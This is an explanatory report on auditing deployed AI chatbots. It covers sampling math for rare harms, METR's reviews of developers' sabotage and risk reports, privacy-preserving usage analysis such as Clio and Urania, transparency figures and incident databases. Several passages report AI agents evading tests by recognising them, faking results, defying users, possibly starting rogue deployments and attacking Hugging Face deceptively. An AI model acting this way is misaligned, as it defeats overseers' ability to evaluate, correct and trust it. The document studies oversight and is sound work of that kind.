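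Even an auditor with full access to the logs has to decide how much to read. Suppose a chatbot gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that a random conversation is harmless is 0.9999, so the chance that *n* random conversations are all harmless is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one failure, the auditor needs that chance to fall to 5%:

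0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For any rare failure, a good shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate, which gives 30,000 in this case.

An auditor can't certify that a harm is rare by testing a few hundred prompts. If a failure occurs in about one in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including one. Even if all 300 were clean, the auditor could say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in 100.

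A rare harm can still affect many people. If each of the 185.6 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature had one conversation a month, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean more than 18,000 harmful conversations a month. An auditor who found no failures in 30,000 conversations could not rule out a failure rate nearly that high.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure they read. If they recognise four out of five, they need 37,500 conversations instead of 30,000. Reading even 30,000 takes 2,500 hours at five minutes each. Software could do most of the reading, but the auditor would have to measure how many failures it missed. A sample from last month may not reflect how the model behaves after the developer updates it.

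Testers who deliberately try to break a model can find a rare failure much faster than auditors who read a random sample of conversations, because testers choose the prompts most likely to cause it. Their tests can show that the failure is possible, but they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter it. An auditor therefore needs random sampling too, which requires either real conversations or a very good imitation of them. Sampling real conversations means reading the private messages of thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, so a sensible auditor would remove names and work on the company's premises.

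### What outside evaluators have done

Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found faults that developers then fixed. METR, an American nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI, has published some of the most detailed accounts of outside access.

METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model might secretly work against the people using it. Anthropic shared the unredacted report and a critical review by its own staff, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. AVERI's proposal counts this review among the first audits at the lowest of the proposal's levels.

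In early 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and METR judged whether the company had good reasons for its redactions. In its executive summary, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misbehaviour was "very low but not negligible". But METR thought that Anthropic's tests might have missed misbehaviour because the model could tell it was being tested. Some minor misbehaviour had escaped those tests. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a new model.

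METR ran a pilot covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to confidential information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

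The companies could not veto METR's final report, but they could redact their own confidential information or leave the pilot without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. METR deserves credit for publishing this, but a regulator would be alarmed to read the same admissions in an auditor's report.

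OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. It first gave the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. They also had too little time to read the records themselves, so they relied on another OpenAI model to analyse many of them. METR called one of that model's summaries substantially misleading because it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

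METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

Anthropic offered METR broader terms for an investigation of break-ins by Anthropic's own models. It agreed to provide transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks and both sides must consent to any extension, so METR would need Anthropic's permission to continue even if it found something serious in week seven.

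### Protection for researchers without an invitation

Researchers can also test AI products without asking the company, as the watchdog that studied "nudify" apps did. But testing whether a filter works may break the company's terms of use. A researcher who repeatedly asks a chatbot for help with a crime looks much like a criminal to the company, which may close the account or threaten to sue.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for independent auditors in 2024. Companies would promise not to take legal action against researchers or close their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing their findings. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but a company that chooses who takes part can exclude its harshest critics.

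In 2025 Longpre and other colleagues also proposed a system for reporting flaws, based on how researchers report security holes in ordinary software. Researchers would fill in a standard form, developers would accept reports of other flaws as well as security ones, and a central body would pass each report to other companies whose models might have the same flaw. The team that tested OpenAI's GPT Store had to report each chatbot separately, and such a system could have helped them.

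People misusing a model might claim to be researchers, so Brundage and colleagues want the protection to depend on following established good practice. They also warn against leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. A company's promise can't protect a researcher from criminal law, so someone testing for child sexual abuse material would need a separate legal exemption.

These protections would place little burden on developers and would help outsiders find faults in products that no auditor has examined. They would not give anyone access to logs, internal models or staff.

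### Payment, standards and trade secrets

A company that pays its auditor can replace one who is too critical, which is a long-standing problem in financial auditing. AVERI's proposal cites Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed after accounting fraud, as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their annual fees. There are only about five frontier developers, so an AI auditor that worked equally for all of them and had no other clients would get about 20% of its income from each.

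Governments could instead collect a fee from developers and use it to pay the auditors, or developers could contribute to a common fund. Anthropic has suggested pooled or government funding. But METR's experience suggests that changing who pays isn't enough, because evaluators also depend on companies for access. The Illinois law partly deals with this by giving auditors access to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, though the developer still chooses the auditor.

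Industry groups object that there is no agreed way to audit AI. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". Their objection has some merit, because auditors in Illinois must follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and few exist for AI. A first set of standards for evaluators now exists, but it mainly covers matters such as independence, access and conflicts of interest, and does not define how much risk is acceptable.

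That supports starting with modest audits more than it supports waiting, because auditors learn which methods work partly by doing audits. Illinois has also given them until 2028 to prepare. AVERI also wants a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. It could compare their work and revoke the credentials of careless auditors.

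Developers also worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or model weights. Companies already let outsiders examine confidential records during mergers, often in controlled rooms and under strict agreements. AI auditors could work the same way. For some tests, new technology can also help protect this information. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a system that hides the model's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the developer. AVERI and then Singapore's AI safety institute used it to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

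The system also stops a developer from training its model on the test questions. But an auditor who can't see the weights can't study the model's internals, and encryption is no substitute for interviewing the engineer who signed the checklist. Trade secrets justify controls on what auditors can copy and publish, but they are a poor reason to keep auditors out altogether.

### When a clean audit misleads

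Financial auditors don't guarantee that a company is free of fraud, but people often think a clean audit means it is. AI audits could create the same false confidence. A company might advertise that its model had "passed an independent audit" when the auditor had spent three weeks testing one version of it. Customers might then trust the model with tasks that nobody had examined.

An audit can also be accurate without leading to any changes. METR's warning about small rogue deployments came from an assessment done months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but METR had no power to make any company improve its controls. Government evaluators inside companies might have that power if Congress gave it to them.

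To prevent false comfort, AVERI proposes stating on every report the level of assurance and what the auditor didn't examine, and withdrawing or downgrading a certificate when the system changes significantly. Auditors should also state the rarest failure their sample could reliably have caught. A company advertising a clean result from 300 random conversations would then have to admit that one conversation in a hundred might still go badly wrong.

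## Measuring use in aggregate and reporting it to the public

The public usually gets only a summary of an independent audit. A company could also publish regular figures on how people use its models, as large social networks publish figures on harmful posts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists, asked generative AI companies to publish such transparency reports in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft.

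### What nobody outside the companies knew

Narayanan and Kapoor list questions that outsiders could not answer. How many people ask chatbots for medical, legal or financial advice, and how often are the answers wrong? How often do AI search tools defame someone, or chatbots produce racist, sexist or politically biased answers? How many people try prohibited uses, such as making disinformation, and how often do they get past the filters? Do the companies enforce their own rules?

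One proposal is that each company define every kind of harm it looks for, explain how it detects each one, publish how often each occurs and assess how well its safeguards work. A company wouldn't have to study every conversation, because a small sample is enough to estimate how often a harm occurs. Software could pick out the conversations about medicine, but an expert would have to judge whether the advice was right.

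Companies have made the most progress in reporting on enforcement. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, the company made 126,597 reports in the same six months to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that passes such reports to the police. Anthropic made 15,079 such reports. The Digital Services Act also requires both companies to publish reports on content moderation, though Anthropic's covers only the features of Claude.ai that fall under the Act.

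These counts show that the companies act, but they are a poor measure of misuse. Anthropic's bans rose eightfold from 1.45 million accounts in the previous half-year, which could mean more misuse, better detection or a few people opening accounts in bulk. The total also doesn't separate dangerous users from people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. The number of child-safety reports isn't the number of offenders either, since OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image.

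The essay's other questions remain mostly unanswered. Companies now publish studies of what people ask AI about, but these rarely establish whether the answers were correct, partly because of how the companies protect privacy.

### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, that Anthropic built to study conversations without having staff read them. Suppose a woman asks Claude what to do about her husband's gambling debts and mentions his name and bank.

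1. Claude summarises the conversation, with instructions to leave out private details. The summary might be "asks for advice on a spouse's gambling debts".
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups summaries with similar numbers. Hers joins others about debt in the family.
3. The system drops groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
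4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group. A further automated check removes any description that contains private information.
5. The system arranges the groups under broader headings, such as personal finance.

An analyst sees the share of conversations that concerned a relative's debts, but never sees the woman's conversation. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

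To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues gave Clio 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. Anthropic ran both tests itself, and the accuracy test covered only topics, which are easier to identify than harm.

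In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design studies for the first time. The company's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes projects by teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each using about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people handed Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. They did this most often when seeking professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions.

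That partly answers the essay's question about advice, but doesn't show how often the advice was wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's method needs a doctor or lawyer to read some of the conversations, while Clio protects privacy by letting nobody read them. Companies could ask users for permission. Anthropic has already used voluntarily shared conversations to check the classifications in an earlier study. People who volunteer their conversations may differ from those who don't, but a doctor could at least check some real answers.

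Anthropic could review the results of the outside studies for privacy problems, confidential information, inaccuracies and material that might help people break its rules. It withheld or edited less than 5% of the categories in each study, mainly those describing how users had got around its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes some of the evidence on how well the safeguards work.

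Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) also warns researchers not to use Clio's open-ended groups to measure how common a harm is. If researchers ask Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. The group's label can then exaggerate the problem, for example by describing ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option give better counts.

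### A mathematical limit on what leaks

Clio's privacy depends on a language model following instructions to omit private details. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that doesn't rely on this. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system adds random noise to the keyword counts and the group sizes. A model then describes each group from its most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

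This gives a guarantee called differential privacy. For any possible set of published results,

P(results with her conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(results without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two probabilities swapped. P means probability, and the designers choose ε and δ. Smaller values give stronger privacy but require more noise.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million conversations in which people made or edited images with Google's Gemini, keeping ε to 0.04 or less. Leaving δ aside, this means that adding one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely, since e^0.04 is about 1.04.

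The guarantee is weaker for a person with many conversations in the sample. According to *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026), such a person can affect both the grouping and several later statistics. With 100 conversations, the 4% limit would become a factor of e^4, or about 55.

Clio has no guarantee of this kind. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that an outsider could recover medical details from up to 65% of the artificial target chats in a local copy of Clio. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but considers such an attack on its live system possible but very difficult. It also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not rule out their kind of attack. Their objection is fair, although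 Kairouz has a stake in the comparison because he also helped design Urania.

### Why rare harms disappear

Differential privacy hides rare harms by design, because it guarantees that no single conversation, even one about planning a shooting, can reliably change the published results.

Clio's minimum group size can also hide rare problems. If a chatbot encourages a dangerous delusion in one conversation out of 10,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. With a minimum of 50, the number Google used in its image study, Clio would drop the group even if it had sorted every case correctly. It might instead merge the cases into a larger group whose label doesn't mention delusions. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially to improve privacy, which will hide more of these cases.

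Researchers can also leave out harms when they choose what to study. Tucker-Ray and colleagues looked at five kinds of image use, including marketing and education. Among recreational images, they kept only groups that matched known social-media trends. Fake nudes of private individuals would probably not have appeared in the results, however many people made them. The omission is reasonable in a study of ordinary uses, but it means the results are not evidence that abuse is rare.

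When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that this use of Clio exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the individual conversations broke the rules. It also showed that Anthropic's filters had wrongly flagged job applications and Dungeons & Dragons statistics and had often missed translations of explicit material. Even this version looks for patterns, so it is little use for finding one extreme case.

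### Misuse reports and users in distress

Companies also publish reports of misuse they have caught. In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and people posing as law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) adds that one user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations, which let OpenAI see activity well beyond its own product.

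These reports are useful to investigators, but the company selects the cases and knows only about the ones it detected. The same problem affects OpenAI's statement, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*, that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. OpenAI may be undercounting the scams, because someone checking a suspicious message usually says so, while a scammer may just ask for a polite business email.

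OpenAI's figures on distress are closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The technology newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, this meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

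OpenAI warns that such rare cases are hard to measure and that its system produces false alarms. If the system wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 users who had no symptoms, those errors would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the 0.07% that OpenAI reported.

Anthropic has published a nearly identical figure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Clio to study 1.5 million Claude conversations and found severe "reality distortion potential" in 0.076% of them. The two figures measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the two chatbots have equally serious problems with delusion.

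| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Users active in a week | Conversations |
| What counted | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Severe potential for a conversation to distort the user's beliefs |
| Result | 0.07% | 0.076% |

Signs of psychosis in users should be counted separately from chatbot errors, because a person can have a psychotic episode while the chatbot responds well, and a chatbot can give a healthy person a false belief. Whether the count is of users, conversations or messages matters just as much. Suppose 10,000 people each have 20 conversations in a week, and seven of them show signs of psychosis. That is 0.07% of users. If each of the seven shows signs in only one conversation, the share of conversations is 7 in 200,000, or 0.0035%. If they show signs in all their conversations, it is 0.07%. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages.

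Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* compares programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT messages with its 33% share of work-related conversations with Claude. Programmers may well prefer Claude, but these figures don't measure how strongly, because one is a share of messages and the other is a share of work-related conversations.

Usage studies also miss harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) found that companionship and roleplay made up less than 0.5% of conversations. It did not follow individual users, so it could not show whether a few people were becoming dependent on the chatbot.

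### Sharing warning signs

Even perfect figures from each company would not show that the man with the photograph had used five apps. Some proposals would combine information from several sources.

*Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes a system for measuring AI use in aggregate. The paper was presented at a symposium of AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. It suggests watching for four signals: a sudden change in the amount of output, repeated use of similar text or structures, invented personas that persist over time, and similar material appearing on several platforms. Software would collect usage statistics, turn them into signals and compare them with normal levels. People would then review anything unusual and record their decisions. The system would not track users or punish anyone automatically.

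Grok's output on X rose about fourteenfold around New Year 2026, so the first signal in Skumanich and Kim's framework would have been obvious. But a count would not have shown that many of the pictures were sexual, and X already had the numbers. The framework is also untested. Skumanich and Kim leave for future work both reporting to regulators and sharing between institutions, the parts that would warn outsiders.

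A regulator could make companies' figures comparable by setting the definitions itself. Each company would answer the same questions about a random sample of its own conversations and report only the counts. An outside auditor would check some of the work. Anthropic's promise to tell American officials about significant patterns of misuse is much looser, because the company decides what is significant. Narayanan and Kapoor think lawmakers should require transparency reports if companies don't publish them voluntarily.

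Companies already share one kind of abuse signal, codes computed from known child abuse images. A company can compare an image's code with these to recognise a known image without anyone sending it a copy. This method, called hash-matching, accounted for 12,614 of Anthropic's 15,079 reports to NCMEC. It doesn't work for images that nobody has catalogued, and prompts vary too much for exact matching. For other abuse, OpenAI says only that it shares insights with partners "where appropriate".

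Companies could exchange scrambled email addresses or payment details of banned users, which might catch the man if he used the same card for all five apps. The danger is that one company's mistaken ban would spread to the others. If Anthropic had automatically shared its bans in early 2026, the owners of 42,000 wrongly banned accounts might have lost access to other services too. A safer scheme would cover only serious abuse that a person has confirmed, and would pass on corrections as quickly as bans.

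### Incident databases and press attention

Public incident databases don't need the companies' cooperation. People submit reports, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, which groups those about the same event. It held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports on October 13, 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news media around the world. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) notes that the two databases' totals can't be compared because their definitions differ.

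*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes how events enter a database as a funnel. Someone must recognise that AI was involved, the case must reach a person who reports it, the report must reach the database, and the case must fit the database's definition. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful events. People recognise AI's role in 500, journalists report 100 of those, 50 of those reports reach the database, and 40 fit its definition. If journalists become more interested in AI and report 200, the database will gain 80 entries instead of 40 without any increase in harm.

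Incident counts can also be biased downward. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that individual failures attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and that this underreporting is probably now the larger effect. Researchers can partly correct for both problems by dividing the number of incidents by some measure of use and checking whether the count rises and falls with Google searches about AI.

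Some harms rarely appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that emotional dependence rarely produces a single event that someone can report. A woman whose photograph has been altered might not want a journalist to write about her. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that databases overrepresent large English-speaking companies, so a famous developer's long list of incidents partly reflects its fame. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) notes that technical failures are less newsworthy and that entries can arrive months late. Compulsory incident reports could fill some of these gaps, but mainly for the most serious cases.

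The databases can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous per user, but they are still useful for learning what can go wrong, including things a company would rather not publish.

### What authorities could still demand

Aggregation protects users' privacy from a report's readers, but as long as the company keeps the original conversations, it can still read them, and an authority may be able to compel it to hand them over.

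OpenAI counts the requests it receives from governments. Content requests seek material such as conversations, while non-content requests seek other account data.

| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 content requests, affecting 84 accounts. It did so for only one of the ten emergency requests. OpenAI allows emergency disclosure when it believes this is necessary to prevent death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2025). These requests are separate from OpenAI's own decisions to refer users to the police.

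The numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though content requests rose elevenfold between the first and last periods in the table. A larger worry is that a government might ask for the records of everyone who discussed a subject, such as a protest, instead of those of one suspect. Reading that many conversations used to be impractical. At Clio's 2024 price, software could sort a million of them for less than $500, and the version used for safety work can link the results to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge the threat to civil liberties and point to strict access controls, but those controls restrict Anthropic's staff and would not stop a court order.

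Lawmakers could prohibit such searches, and companies could delete conversations sooner. Early deletion has little effect on public statistics, because a company can count what it needs within days and keep only the totals. It hinders investigations of particular people much more. For example, OpenAI could not have given the police Van Rootselaar's second account after the shooting if it had already deleted it.
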